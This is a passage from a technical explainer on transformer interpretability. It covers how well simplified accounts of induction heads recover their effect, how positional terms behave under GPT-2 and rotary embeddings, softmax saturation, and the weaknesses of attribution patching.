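|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Average attention, last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| L0H0 and the same-token heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
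| Same-token heads replaced by attention to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Special cases added for L0H0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

Recovery alone isn't enough to rank these accounts. Running the entire first layer on the real text would recover 100% but explain nothing about that layer. The 86% account recovers five points less than the 91% account, but it states what three heads contribute and where L0H0 reads from. The 89% account recovers three points more than the 86% account by adding a list of exceptions. The 86% account may be the most useful of the three for someone who wants to know how the induction heads find their target. Someone searching for texts on which the mechanism fails would need the exceptions.

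All of these figures come from tokens chosen because induction tends to help after them. Recovery was lower when the researchers included every token.

### How losses on separate paths combine

The last column of the table shows a pattern that helps in planning such tests. Multiplying the separate recoveries for queries, keys and values predicts the combined result to within about a percentage point in every row. Adding the losses is less accurate for the textbook account, which loses 49 points on queries, 21 on keys and 10 on values. A total loss of 80 points would leave 20%, but the measured recovery is 35%.

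Multiplying the fractions recovered on the query, key and value paths makes some sense, because the score multiplies the query by the key, and the head's output multiplies the attention by the value. If this pattern held, an account that recovers 90% on each path separately would recover about 73% overall. A researcher who tested the paths one at a time could easily overestimate the account by a wide margin.

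But the softmax and the loss are not simple products, so this is a rule of thumb for one model and one measure. It failed in a follow-up study that used a stricter measure.

### A stricter test on every token

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) studies a model with the same design and the same roles for L0H0, L1H5 and L1H6. It measures the absolute change in loss on every token, not only after tokens that favour induction. Its method, path patching, also feeds the real text along some paths through the model and another text along the rest.

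The textbook account explained 28.2% of the effect. Taken separately, its claims about queries, keys and values explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1%. The product of these three numbers is 17%, well below the 28.2% for the claims combined. One likely reason is that the damage overlaps. If a damaged query has already moved attention away from "sat", damaging the key as well does little further harm to that prediction.

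Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the same first improvement. Letting the current token reach the query through all the first-layer heads raised the query account to 72.6%. A similar change brought the value account to 86.2%. The key account barely changed, reaching 55.8% when the previous token could arrive through any first-layer head. All three changes together explained 48.6%, and a three-token window raised this to 55.2%.

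They then looked at individual predictions to see what was missing. In a text that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and later the Newport Jazz Festival, the original model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport". With the simplified heads, the model gives "Folk" a lower probability and so has a lower loss on "Jazz". A signed average would count this as an improvement, even though the simplified heads do not reproduce what the original heads do.

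Many of the other errors involved names that had appeared before, whether or not the preceding word matched. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that L1H5 also does what they call parroting, in which it attends to words that tend to recur once a text has mentioned them. In one example, it repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC". Parroting requires the key to contain the token's own identity, which the textbook account leaves out. Adding that path for L1H5 raised the explained share from 55.2% to 73.5%.

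The part of L1H5's key that supports induction depends on the previous token, while the part that supports parroting depends on the key token itself. A fixed token vector is therefore right only for the parroting part. The two parts' contributions are added in the score, and the softmax then turns the total into attention. Redwood Research's account may have done better partly because its three-token window already let the key token influence the keys, and partly because it used easier tokens and an easier measure.

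Results on narrower sets of predictions support the distinction. After tokens that favour induction, the average absolute error was 0.907 when none of the induction heads' input was real and 0.219 under the three-token account, which therefore explained 76% of the error. When the correct answer was a less common word that had already appeared, the corresponding errors were 1.444 and 0.777, so the account explained only 46%.

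Even a high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient, and the model may also use the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If ten components always vote the same way, any six of them determine the result, but the other four are also part of the mechanism. In the two-layer model, information about the current token reaches the query directly and through several heads, so some of these copies may be redundant on ordinary text.

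The same redundancy explains why both studies used a single replacement text for each example. Suppose three paths carry copies of the same token. If the replacements for all three come from one other text, the induction head receives a consistent signal about the wrong token. Replacements from three different texts would give it a mixture that might never occur in a normal run, and the resulting damage would be weak evidence about whether the paths matter.

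### Deciding how to treat each earlier head

These experiments suggest that researchers studying other heads in later layers can start with the simplest input and add detail only where a test shows that it is missing.

1. Measure the loss with the head intact and with its input taken from another text. If the gap is tiny, there is little to explain on this dataset.
2. Separate the query, key and value inputs, and restrict each one to token embeddings or effective embeddings. The weakest path shows where earlier heads matter most.
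3. On that path, give every earlier head a typical attention pattern while letting it read the real tokens. Drop any head whose output can come from another text without harm. Keep the typical pattern for any head that passes this test but fails when dropped.
4. For a head that fails with its typical pattern, run it normally. If this restores the loss, compare its real and typical patterns on the predictions that improved.
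5. Look for a rule that describes the difference, such as attending to copies of the current token. Replace the head with that rule and take the remainder from another text. If the loss stays low, use the rule.
6. If no short rule works, run the head in full and list it as an unexplained part of the account.
7. Test all the choices together on new texts, using both the signed and the absolute change in loss.

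In the two-layer model, this leads to using average patterns for most heads, a same-token rule for L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5, and either a rule with exceptions or the real pattern for L0H0. The right choice can differ between paths. For example, L0H0's exact pattern matters for the keys, but the queries recovered 97% without it.

Deeper models present two difficulties. First, the same-token rule is exact only in the first layer, where every copy of a word has the same vector. By layer 4, the vectors for two copies of "Democratic" contain different context, so attending to one is no longer equivalent to attending to the other. Second, there are many more heads to test, and some act through others. For example, a head in layer 1 may change what a previous-token head in layer 4 copies, which then changes an induction head's key in layer 5.

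### Inputs to induction heads in pretrained models

Most claims about induction heads in large models don't specify the heads' inputs. Olsson and colleagues defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs. A head can pass that test whether its key comes from one previous-token head or from many components. In 2024, *Universal Response* described the composition of induction behaviour in large language models as an open question, and noted that researchers had not managed to scale the two-layer analysis to these models.

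GPT-2 Small has far more candidate heads than the two-layer model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* classifies ten of its heads as previous-token heads, three as duplicate-token heads and six as induction heads. Eight of the previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 4, so they could all contribute to the key of an induction head in layer 5. The composed formula would then need a sum over eight heads instead of a single $W^p_{OV}$, and the input vectors to these heads would no longer be plain embeddings.

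*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines one of those induction heads, L5H5, by splitting its weights into components that respond to recognisable inputs. On a sentence about John and Mary, the most important query component responded to names, and the most important key component responded to tokens that followed a name. Editing both removed the induction pattern entirely. These results support the idea that the key carries information about the previous token. But a match on names in general couldn't distinguish the position after "John" from the position after "Mary". If the head makes that distinction, other components must supply it.

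*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found both induction heads and previous-token heads in three larger models, each with about a billion active parameters. Both kinds formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. To test the induction heads, Xu gave the models sequences in which a random pair "A B" appeared once and A appeared again at the end. Removing a small group of induction heads harmed the prediction of B much more than removing random heads from the same layers. However, the intact models predicted B correctly only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose. The test also removes the induction heads themselves, so it can't show how much of their input comes from previous-token heads.

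Several heads may share the work of passing on the previous token. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into small components, most of which spanned several heads within a layer. They found that previous-token behaviour was distributed across heads in this way, using non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. Different heads may therefore pass on different information about the same token. Replacing them with one idealised previous-token head would then lose some of that information, even if every head had a perfect previous-token pattern.

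Masked language models offer a cleaner test of the query. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The embedding at a masked position is the same whatever the missing word is, so it gives the query nothing to match. The first layer has to supply the neighbouring tokens to both the query and the key. When they split the induction heads' scores into products of query and key components, the largest product had the same first-layer pathway in the query and the key.

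They also found that the match extends beyond the nearest neighbours. Repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by only 0.03 when no neighbours matched. When the nearest neighbour on both sides matched, the gain was 2.28, and a second matching pair raised it to 4.29. Extending the match further added almost nothing. Removing a head that attends two places away caused a drop of between 0.4 and 0.7, compared with about 2 for a head that attends to an adjacent token. This resembles the three-token window in the 2022 experiment, although these models have a different training objective and are very small.

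The two-head description remains common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that a previous-token head and an induction head are sufficient to implement induction in the two-layer model, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. These two heads are enough to build a model that repeats sequences. The 35% is instead the share of two trained heads' usefulness on ordinary text that remains when their inputs come only from that simple circuit. For pretrained models, the 2026 studies identify some of the inputs but don't report a comparable percentage for queries, keys and values.

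## Dropping or keeping the positional terms

The standard account of induction relies on a head that attends to the previous token, and a table of token pairs cannot describe such a head. In the text "no no no no", every key comes from the same token, so a table gives all the positions the same score. For many other heads, ignoring position changes very little. How much it changes depends on how the model represents position and what the head does with it.

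### Four products in one score

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 reads $x_i = E_{t_i} + p_i$, the token embedding plus the position vector. Leaving out normalisation, biases and the constant divisor, its score is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = E_{t_i}^\top W_{QK} E_{t_j} + E_{t_i}^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} E_{t_j} + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

A token table contains only the first product. The other three can express different kinds of behaviour.

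| Product (query with key) | Example of what it can express |
|---|---|
| Token with token | "in" attends to "keep" wherever the two words are |
| Token with position | A full stop attends to the start of the text |
| Position with token | Attention to names grows later in the text |
| Position with position | Every position attends to the one before it |

The softmax doesn't cancel any of these products, because each can differ between keys. But part of what the table discards depends only on the key token. This part is the term $\bar p^\top W_{QK} E_{t_j}$ in the third product, where $\bar p$ is the average of all the position vectors. It acts like a query bias, and adding $\bar p$ to every query vector keeps it in the table.

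Dropping the rest is harmless when it hardly differs between the positions competing for attention. Suppose "love" beats its only competitor by 4 on content, and the competitor has a positional advantage of 0.2. Including position lowers the attention on "love" only from 0.982 to 0.978. But a weak positional preference can add up over a long text. If the positional score falls by 0.01 for each token of distance, "love" would lose 5 by being 500 tokens further back than its competitor, which is more than its advantage of 4 on content.

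Dropping the positional terms removes the whole explanation of where a previous-token head looks. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head with no positional encoding can't learn to attend only to the previous token, or only to the current one. The proof uses repeated tokens, as in "no no no no".

Layer normalisation complicates the four-way split because it divides the token and position vectors by a shared scale. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way around this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. For a query at position $n$, he approximates each key as a content part plus a positional part. The content part normalises the key's token embedding together with $p_n$, as if the key were at the query's position. The positional part is the difference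 $p_j - p_n$, divided by a length that doesn't depend on the token. Exponentiating a sum gives a product, so the attention weight becomes

$$A_{nj} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{nj}\,\text{content}_{nj}}{\sum_{k \le n} \text{pos}_{nk}\,\text{content}_{nk}} ,$$

where $\text{pos}_{nj}$ is the attention pattern the head would have if all the keys had the same content.

When Gibson tested this on six heads and 100 web texts, it typically moved only about 5% of the attention to different positions. He also found that the positional factor depends mostly on distance and only weakly on the query token. A single curve of weight against distance can therefore replace much of the second and fourth products.

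The shape of that curve shows whether a token table is good enough. In the first layer, Gibson found heads whose positional weight is uniform, heads whose weight decays slowly, and local heads, which concentrate on nearby tokens. A table suits the uniform heads best. For a local head, it would give a word the same score whether it was two or 200 tokens back. The six heads in the accuracy test all had slowly decaying weights, so the 5% figure doesn't apply to local heads.

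### Position in later layers

Redwood Research could largely ignore position because its two-layer model adds each position vector $p_i$ only to the inputs of queries and keys, so $p_i$ never enters the residual stream. The researchers could trace the information the first layer added about each token without also tracing copies of $p_i$.

Their account still depends on position, because L0H0 needs it to find the previous token. They took that attention pattern as given and asked what the induction heads did with L0H0's output. The induction heads' own scores also contain positional products, but the resampling test couldn't show whether these matter, because the position vectors are the same in every text.

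GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, where every later layer can read or change them. An informal online post describes an experiment that averaged GPT-2 Small's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. The model's output barely changed, and performance only began to break down with groups of about 50 to 100. The attention patterns of three previous-token heads (L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11) looked nearly the same. The post also reports that averaging seemed to make little difference to most of the model's 144 heads but to matter for L0H4 and L0H7, though this was based on a quick look at plots, without a numerical measure.

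The experiment doesn't show that most heads ignore position. Averaging in groups of ten removes fine distinctions, but a head can still distinguish position 20 from position 200. The model can also recover some positional information without any position vectors, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, a head that attends evenly to all of those tokens will produce different outputs at different positions.

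To find out what positional information reaches later layers, the same author ran GPT-2 Small on a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average residual stream vector, leaving vectors that depend only on position. By layer 2, these vectors differed considerably from the original $p_i$, although they lay in nearly the same subspace. Averaging them in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged the head's attention pattern, whereas averaging the original vectors had not. A formula for a layer 2 head that used the original $p_i$ would therefore have the wrong input.

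L2H2 also shows why it can be a mistake to treat content and position as alternatives. Its positional products rise towards later positions, so on their own they would make the head attend to the current token. Its token products give a low score to keys that match the current token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. The token products alone would not favour recent positions. L4H11, by contrast, seems to combine signals from several earlier previous-token heads, and averaging the positional vectors just before it did little damage.

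### A recency bias without position vectors

Removing $p_i$ from a formula doesn't always remove the effect of position. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, another informal post, tests a two-layer attention-only model on random sequences that contain A B, later contain A C, and end with A. An induction head that only matched tokens would attend to B and C equally.

When both earlier copies of A were far from the end, the model gave B and C about the same probability. When the second copy was within four tokens of the end, the probability of C rose clearly, while B's stayed about the same. The induction head, L1H6, also attended more to C when C was closer to the end. On random sequences of 48 tokens, the head's average attention still rose towards later positions, though with some noise.

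The trend remained after the author removed the position vectors entirely, and also after the author removed almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads. The author suggests that averaging is the likely cause. A head that attends evenly to $n$ unrelated tokens outputs the average of their values, whose length shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At position 2 it is about 0.71 times the length of a single value, and at position 50 about 0.14 times. The author does not trace how a shorter output leads to a higher attention score.

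The direction of such effects can differ in other models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the same restriction to earlier tokens gives the start of the text more influence as layers are added. A recency correction taken from a two-layer model may therefore be wrong for a deep one.

### Rotary embeddings make the matrix depend on distance

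Rotary position embedding (RoPE), used in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, has no position vector to drop. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R$ be the matrix that rotates each pair by its angle for one token. A query at position $i$ is rotated $i$ times and a key at position $j$ is rotated $j$ times, so the score before the constant divisor is

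$$(R^i W_Q x_i)^\top (R^j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \underbrace{W_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}\, W_K}_{W_{QK}(\Delta)}\, x_j, \qquad \Delta = i - j .$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on $\Delta$, so the score is still bilinear at any fixed distance.

The contribution of a single pair is easier to read in terms of lengths and angles. If pair $m$ turns by $g_m$ radians per token, it contributes

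$$\lVert q_m \rVert\, \lVert k_m \rVert \cos(g_m \Delta + a_m - b_m),$$

where $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the angles of the query and key before rotation. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000.

If a head has just one pair, and the query and key are both $(2, 0)$ before rotation, the score is $4\cos(g\Delta)$.

| Distance in tokens | Score with the fast rotation | Score with the slow rotation |
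|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −1.66 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −3.96 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 3.98 |
| 10,000 | −3.81 | 2.16 |

Over a few tokens, we can treat the slow rotation as constant, but not the fast one. Because a pair's contribution varies with the cosine of its angle, it changes by at most a tenth of $\lVert q_m \rVert \lVert k_m \rVert$ if the pair turns by less than 0.1 radians over the distances of interest. The slowest pair stays within this limit for 1,000 tokens, but a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token stays within it for only ten.

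The fast rotation makes a previous-token head possible. If the query starts one radian behind the key, the score becomes $4\cos(\Delta - 1)$, which peaks at a distance of 1. The score is almost as high at a distance of 7, where the fast pair is nearly a full turn past the peak. Adding a second pair that turns by 0.5 radians per token, with its query half a radian behind, separates the two distances. The total score is then 8 at a distance of 1 and −0.12 at a distance of 7.

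This pattern can be independent of the words only if all the keys share a component that the query can match. That component contributes a term that depends only on distance, much like the position-with-position product in GPT-2. But the other terms also change with distance. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) explains that additive schemes combine separate content and position signals, whereas RoPE changes the content interactions.

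### What a fixed or average distance loses

Multiplying $W_Q^\top$ by $W_K$ in a rotary model gives $W_{QK}(0)$, the matrix for a token attending to itself. Using this matrix for every pair of positions assumes that the rotations don't matter. In the example with the fast pair, this gives a score of 4 at a distance of 3, where the real score is −3.96.

Averaging $W_{QK}(\Delta)$ over many distances mostly removes the fast pairs, because their positive and negative scores cancel. Over distances 0 to 6, the fast pair's average score is 0.41 and the slow pair's is 4.00. The averaged matrix is a reasonable content table for a head that relies on slow pairs. But averaging the previous-token head above in this way removes its preference for the previous token.

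Multiplying the table by one curve that declines with distance generally won't correct it. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, some key receives its highest attention at that distance. They also showed that the expected score of random queries and keys is zero at every distance, so RoPE doesn't automatically favour nearby tokens.

The preferred distance can also depend on the words, because the angles $a_m$ and $b_m$ come from the content of the query and key and shift the distance at which the cosine peaks. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this an entanglement of "what" and "where". It proposes PoPE, a scheme in which content controls only the lengths, while position and a learned constant control the angles.

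On a task that requires finding, for example, the letter three places to the left of "z" in a string, small models averaged 11% accuracy when trained with RoPE and 95% when trained with PoPE. PoPE also gave slightly better predictions on web text in models with 124 to 774 million parameters. These results show that the entanglement can hinder learning, but they don't measure how much a fixed-distance formula loses in a model already trained with RoPE.

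Kamath and colleagues acknowledged that they left position out of their "Aunt Sally" example, and noted that position might matter for induction when a text mentions several names with titles. If "Aunt Mary" appears after "Aunt Sally", a formula based only on content wouldn't explain why the model should favour the more recent name.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which a head must find the last of several occurrences of a symbol. They proved that one head can solve it with two pairs. The pair that doesn't rotate can match the symbol at any distance, and the pair that rotates can favour the latest match. In their experiments, a one-head model with only one rotation angle couldn't solve the task. If the distance were fixed in the two-pair head, it could still find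 the symbol but couldn't choose between its occurrences.

### How trained models use fast and slow rotations

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the query and key pairs in Gemma 7B, a Google model with 128 pairs per head. In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones, so they could affect the scores most. The fast pairs were most active in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using them, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token. The results in Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

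Lengths give only an upper limit on a pair's contribution, because a long query and a long key contribute nothing when they are at right angles. Some heads also use both fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma 7B attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token and otherwise attends to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the head uses fast pairs to detect the apostrophe, and they believe a slow pair handles the start marker. A table based only on the slow pairs would leave out the apostrophe detection, which determines which of the two tokens the head attends to.

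They also trained models with 2 billion parameters and stopped the slowest quarter of the pairs from rotating. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.441 on Wikipedia text, against 4.463 for standard RoPE and 4.859 with no positional encoding. This supports treating the slowest rotations as constant within these models' context of 8,000 tokens. However, leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead gave 4.459, so a good average score doesn't show that the affected pairs are unimportant to particular heads.

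Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a way to judge from the weights whether a fixed matrix is likely to be adequate. He writes

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_{QK}(0) + P(\Delta),$$

and averages the squared size of $P(\Delta)$, relative to that of $W_{QK}(0)$, over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. A ratio of zero means that $W_{QK}(0)$ is exact at all those distances.

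In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with stronger induction behaviour tended to have lower ratios, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ratios, and in one model they were among the lowest 7%. Induction heads are therefore better candidates for a fixed table than most heads. But the ratio describes only what a head's weights allow, and the head may behave differently on real inputs. A small $P(\Delta)$ can still determine which of two keys gets more attention when their content scores are nearly equal.

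### Models that keep some coordinates unrotated

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The score is then the exact sum of an unrotated part, which uses the same matrix at every distance, and a rotated part, whose matrix changes with distance. Researchers can drop either part and measure the result.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares attention with and without the positional terms for L14H1, a head with 192 unrotated and 64 rotated coordinates. On strings of nested brackets, the full head's highest attention weight fell on the matching opening bracket in 17.57% of cases. The figure was 15.27% with only the unrotated coordinates and 0.041% with only the rotated ones. Dropping the rotated coordinates therefore kept about 87% of the head's success rate, although even the full head usually attended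 most to something else.

A second test kept the position fixed and replaced the matching bracket's key with one from another sequence that had a different type of bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Much of the attention depended on the content of the key, but about a third of it remained when the bracket type was wrong.

Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2, also keeps rotated and unrotated parts separate, and it computes the unrotated part of each key from a compressed vector shared by all heads. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind and tested what a linear classifier could read from the compressed vector. In layer 12, the classifier correctly determined whether a token referred to a character 95.5% of the time. It identified which of 16 position ranges a token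 was in 21.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% from the full residual stream.

The compressed vector, although described as containing only content, retains some information about position, since accuracy is above the 6.25% expected by chance. The rotated part can also contain content, because it reads the residual stream directly. The architecture makes the two parts easy to separate exactly, but a researcher still has to check what each one carries.

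### Shifting and shuffling positions

The most direct way to check a positional simplification is to change the positions and see whether the attention changes as the explanation predicts. In GPT-2, a researcher can replace each $p_i$ with $p_{i+50}$. If the explanation depends only on words and relative distances, the attention pattern should keep its shape.

Shifting every position by the same amount is a useless test for a model whose only positional encoding is RoPE, because the distances between tokens, and therefore the scores, stay the same. The researcher has to change the distance between the query and the key. Inserting extra words does this, but it also changes the outputs of earlier layers. A cleaner method is to keep the head's queries and keys from a normal run and recalculate the scores with different distances.

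Shuffling a text separates a head's attention to words from its attention to positions. Urrutia and colleagues call a head symbolic if each key keeps its score when keys swap positions, and positional if each position keeps its score. In practice, they divide a text into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the average attention on each block before and after.

Suppose the first block receives an average weight of 0.6 and the second 0.1. If the weights become 0.1 and 0.6 after the swap, the attention has followed the words. If they remain 0.6 and 0.1, it has stayed with the positions. If both blocks receive 0.3 before and after, the test can't show which happened. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be both fully positional and fully symbolic only when its attention is uniform in this way.

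They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B on texts listing 256 people and their favourite colours. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in late layers tended to be symbolic. When they examined each rotation speed separately, they found that slow pairs were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast pairs with positional behaviour. The fastest pairs often spread attention almost evenly. A head's scores also changed with where the person in question appeared in the list, so one prompt isn't enough to classify it.

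The result also depends on what is swapped. In GPT-2, a residual stream vector contains positional information, so moving the whole vector moves its old positional information along with the content. For an induction head, swapping single words can separate "sat" from the "cat" before it and destroy the match the head is supposed to find. Swapping "cat sat" together preserves most of that match.

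Another check is to test the explanation on texts longer than those used to build it. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained models on two similar tasks, one that required following numbers to a position and another that required following matching letters. The models could solve the letter task on substantially longer sequences than the number task. If an explanation uses one fixed matrix for both positional and symbolic heads, its errors are likely to appear at different lengths for the two kinds.

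## Handling competition between positions in the softmax

The softmax makes the attention a position receives depend on the scores of all the positions the head can read. A position with a score of 6 receives 0.995 of the attention if there are two other positions with scores of 0, but only 0.29 if there are 1,000 of them. So a formula that gives a position's score exactly, including the effect of distance, is not enough to determine how much attention the position receives. In L10H7, for example, explaining why "love" has a high score only partly explains why the head attends to it.

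### What is exact and what is approximate

For a fixed query, write $s_i$ for the score of position $i$ and $A_i$ for its attention weight. Both weights in a ratio have the same denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{A_i}{A_k} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_k}}, \qquad \log\frac{A_i}{A_k} = s_i - s_k .$$

The ratio of two positions' attention weights is exactly the exponential of the difference between their scores, whatever the rest of the text contains. Contributions that add in the score therefore multiply in the ratio. Suppose one position's score is 2 higher than another's, and a name-related part of the key supplies 1.5 of that difference. The name-related part multiplies the ratio by 4.48 and everything else multiplies it by 1.65, giving a ratio of 7.39.

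A single weight has no such identity. Writing $Z$ for the sum of all the exponentials, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z} - \frac{e^{2s_i}}{Z^2} = A_i(1 - A_i), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_i} = -A_i A_k \quad (k \neq i).$$

If several scores change by small amounts $\Delta s_k$, the weight on position $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta A_i \approx A_i\Big(\Delta s_i - \sum_k A_k\, \Delta s_k\Big).$$

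The sum is the average change in score, weighted by attention. A position gains attention only if its score rises by more than this average.

In the toy text "Mary Rose thanked", scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising the score of "Mary" by 1 increases its weight to 0.844. The linear estimate of the new weight is $0.665 + 0.665 \times 0.335 = 0.888$, which overstates the increase by about a quarter. The weights on "Rose" and "thanked" fall to 0.114 and 0.042, but "Rose" still has 2.72 times the weight of "thanked", as the identity requires.

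### Saturation

The linear estimate is much less accurate when one position already has nearly all the attention. Scores of 6, 0 and 0 give the first position a weight of 0.995. The derivative of that weight with respect to its score is $0.995 \times 0.005$, or about 0.005, so the estimate predicts that lowering the score from 6 to 0 would reduce the weight by only 0.03. The weight actually drops to 0.333, a fall more than 20 times as large.

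To see why, hold the other scores fixed. The weight then follows an S-shaped curve,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - c)}}, \qquad c = \log \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_k} .$$

The position gets half the attention when its score equals the threshold $c$, which is $\log 2$, or 0.69, in this example. The curve is steep near the threshold and almost flat far above it, which researchers call saturation. At a score of 6, the slope is too small to show that attention drops steeply at lower scores.

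The curve is also flat far below the threshold. Each of the two competitors has a weight of 0.0025. Raising one competitor's score by 6 would bring its weight to 0.017 according to the linear estimate, but its weight actually rises to 0.499, tying with the leader.

Saturation makes it impossible to assign a fixed amount of attention to each part of a score. Suppose three earlier components contribute equally to the score of 6. Removing one lowers the weight from 0.995 to 0.965, removing a second lowers it to 0.787, and removing the third lowers it to 0.333. The first removal lowers the weight by only 0.03, while the last lowers it by 0.45. A researcher who removes each component separately, leaving the other two in place, might conclude that none of them matters much.

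### Gradient-based estimates and their repair

Saturation matters in practice because researchers often use gradients to search a model for important components. Swapping in an internal vector's value from another prompt, which is called activation patching, requires a separate run of the model for every vector. Attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to estimate all the effects. If a vector is $v$ on the original prompt and $v'$ on the other, the estimated effect on a measure of the output $L$ is

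$$(v' - v)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} .$$

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with real patching results in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test used a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and Spain as the country, with Beijing and China as the alternative. In the largest model, attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Many of these changed some attention weight a lot when replaced, as would be expected from saturation.

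Missing an important component is worse here than including an unimportant one, because a researcher can check the top candidates by patching them properly but would have to patch everything else to find any important components the estimate missed.

Kramár and colleagues' repair calculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries, keys and attention weights.
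2. Insert a query or key from the second prompt into the first, and recompute the attention weights that depend on it.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. On the Barcelona prompt, it removed many of the errors among the attention components and accounted for most of the improvement. A second repair dealt with positive and negative effects that nearly cancel. However, Kramár and colleagues used few prompts, often a single pair, so the benefit may differ elsewhere. The repaired method still assumes that the output changes linearly with the attention weights.

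A later paper, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), adds the next term of the approximation. It splits the error of attribution patching into a dominant quadratic term, which takes one extra derivative calculation, and a smaller cubic remainder. Applied to the softmax alone, a quadratic term works well in the first example above, giving 0.851 when the true weight is 0.844. In the saturated example, it predicts a fall of 0.12, but the real fall is still much larger, at 0.66, because the remainder is no longer small when a change crosses the whole curve.

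Another approach makes the softmax less saturated when calculating gradients. GIM, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes to Edin and colleagues, divides the scores by 2 before the softmax in the backward pass and leaves the model's output unchanged. In the saturated example, this raises the predicted fall from 0.03 to 0.25. In the first example it overcorrects, predicting a rise of 0.125 when the real one is 0.179. GIM takes little compute, but recomputing the softmax is more accurate for studying a particular query or key.

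### When another position takes over

Competition can also hide an important position even if the researcher measures its effect exactly. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to the attention weight on position $k$. The gradient with respect to a score is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k\, g_k\Big).$$

Attending more to position $j$ helps only if that position is more useful than the head's current average. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the score's gradient can be close to zero even when $g_j$ is large, and calls the cause "attention self-repair".

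Suppose a text has two copies of "Mary", each with a score of 6, and eight other positions with scores of 0. The two copies together receive 0.990 of the attention. If one copy's score drops to 0, most of its attention shifts to the other copy, and their combined share is still 0.981. If both scores drop to 0, the combined share falls to 0.2.

Recomputing the softmax gives the correct effect of changing either copy alone, but that effect is tiny, so both copies would still rank as unimportant. The researcher has to change them together, which means grouping repeated words, or other positions from which the head reads nearly the same value, before testing their effect.

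### The first token as a resting place

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. Baroni and colleagues' counts for GPT-2 suggest that many heads put their spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a head writes little when it attends there, doing so effectively turns the head off.

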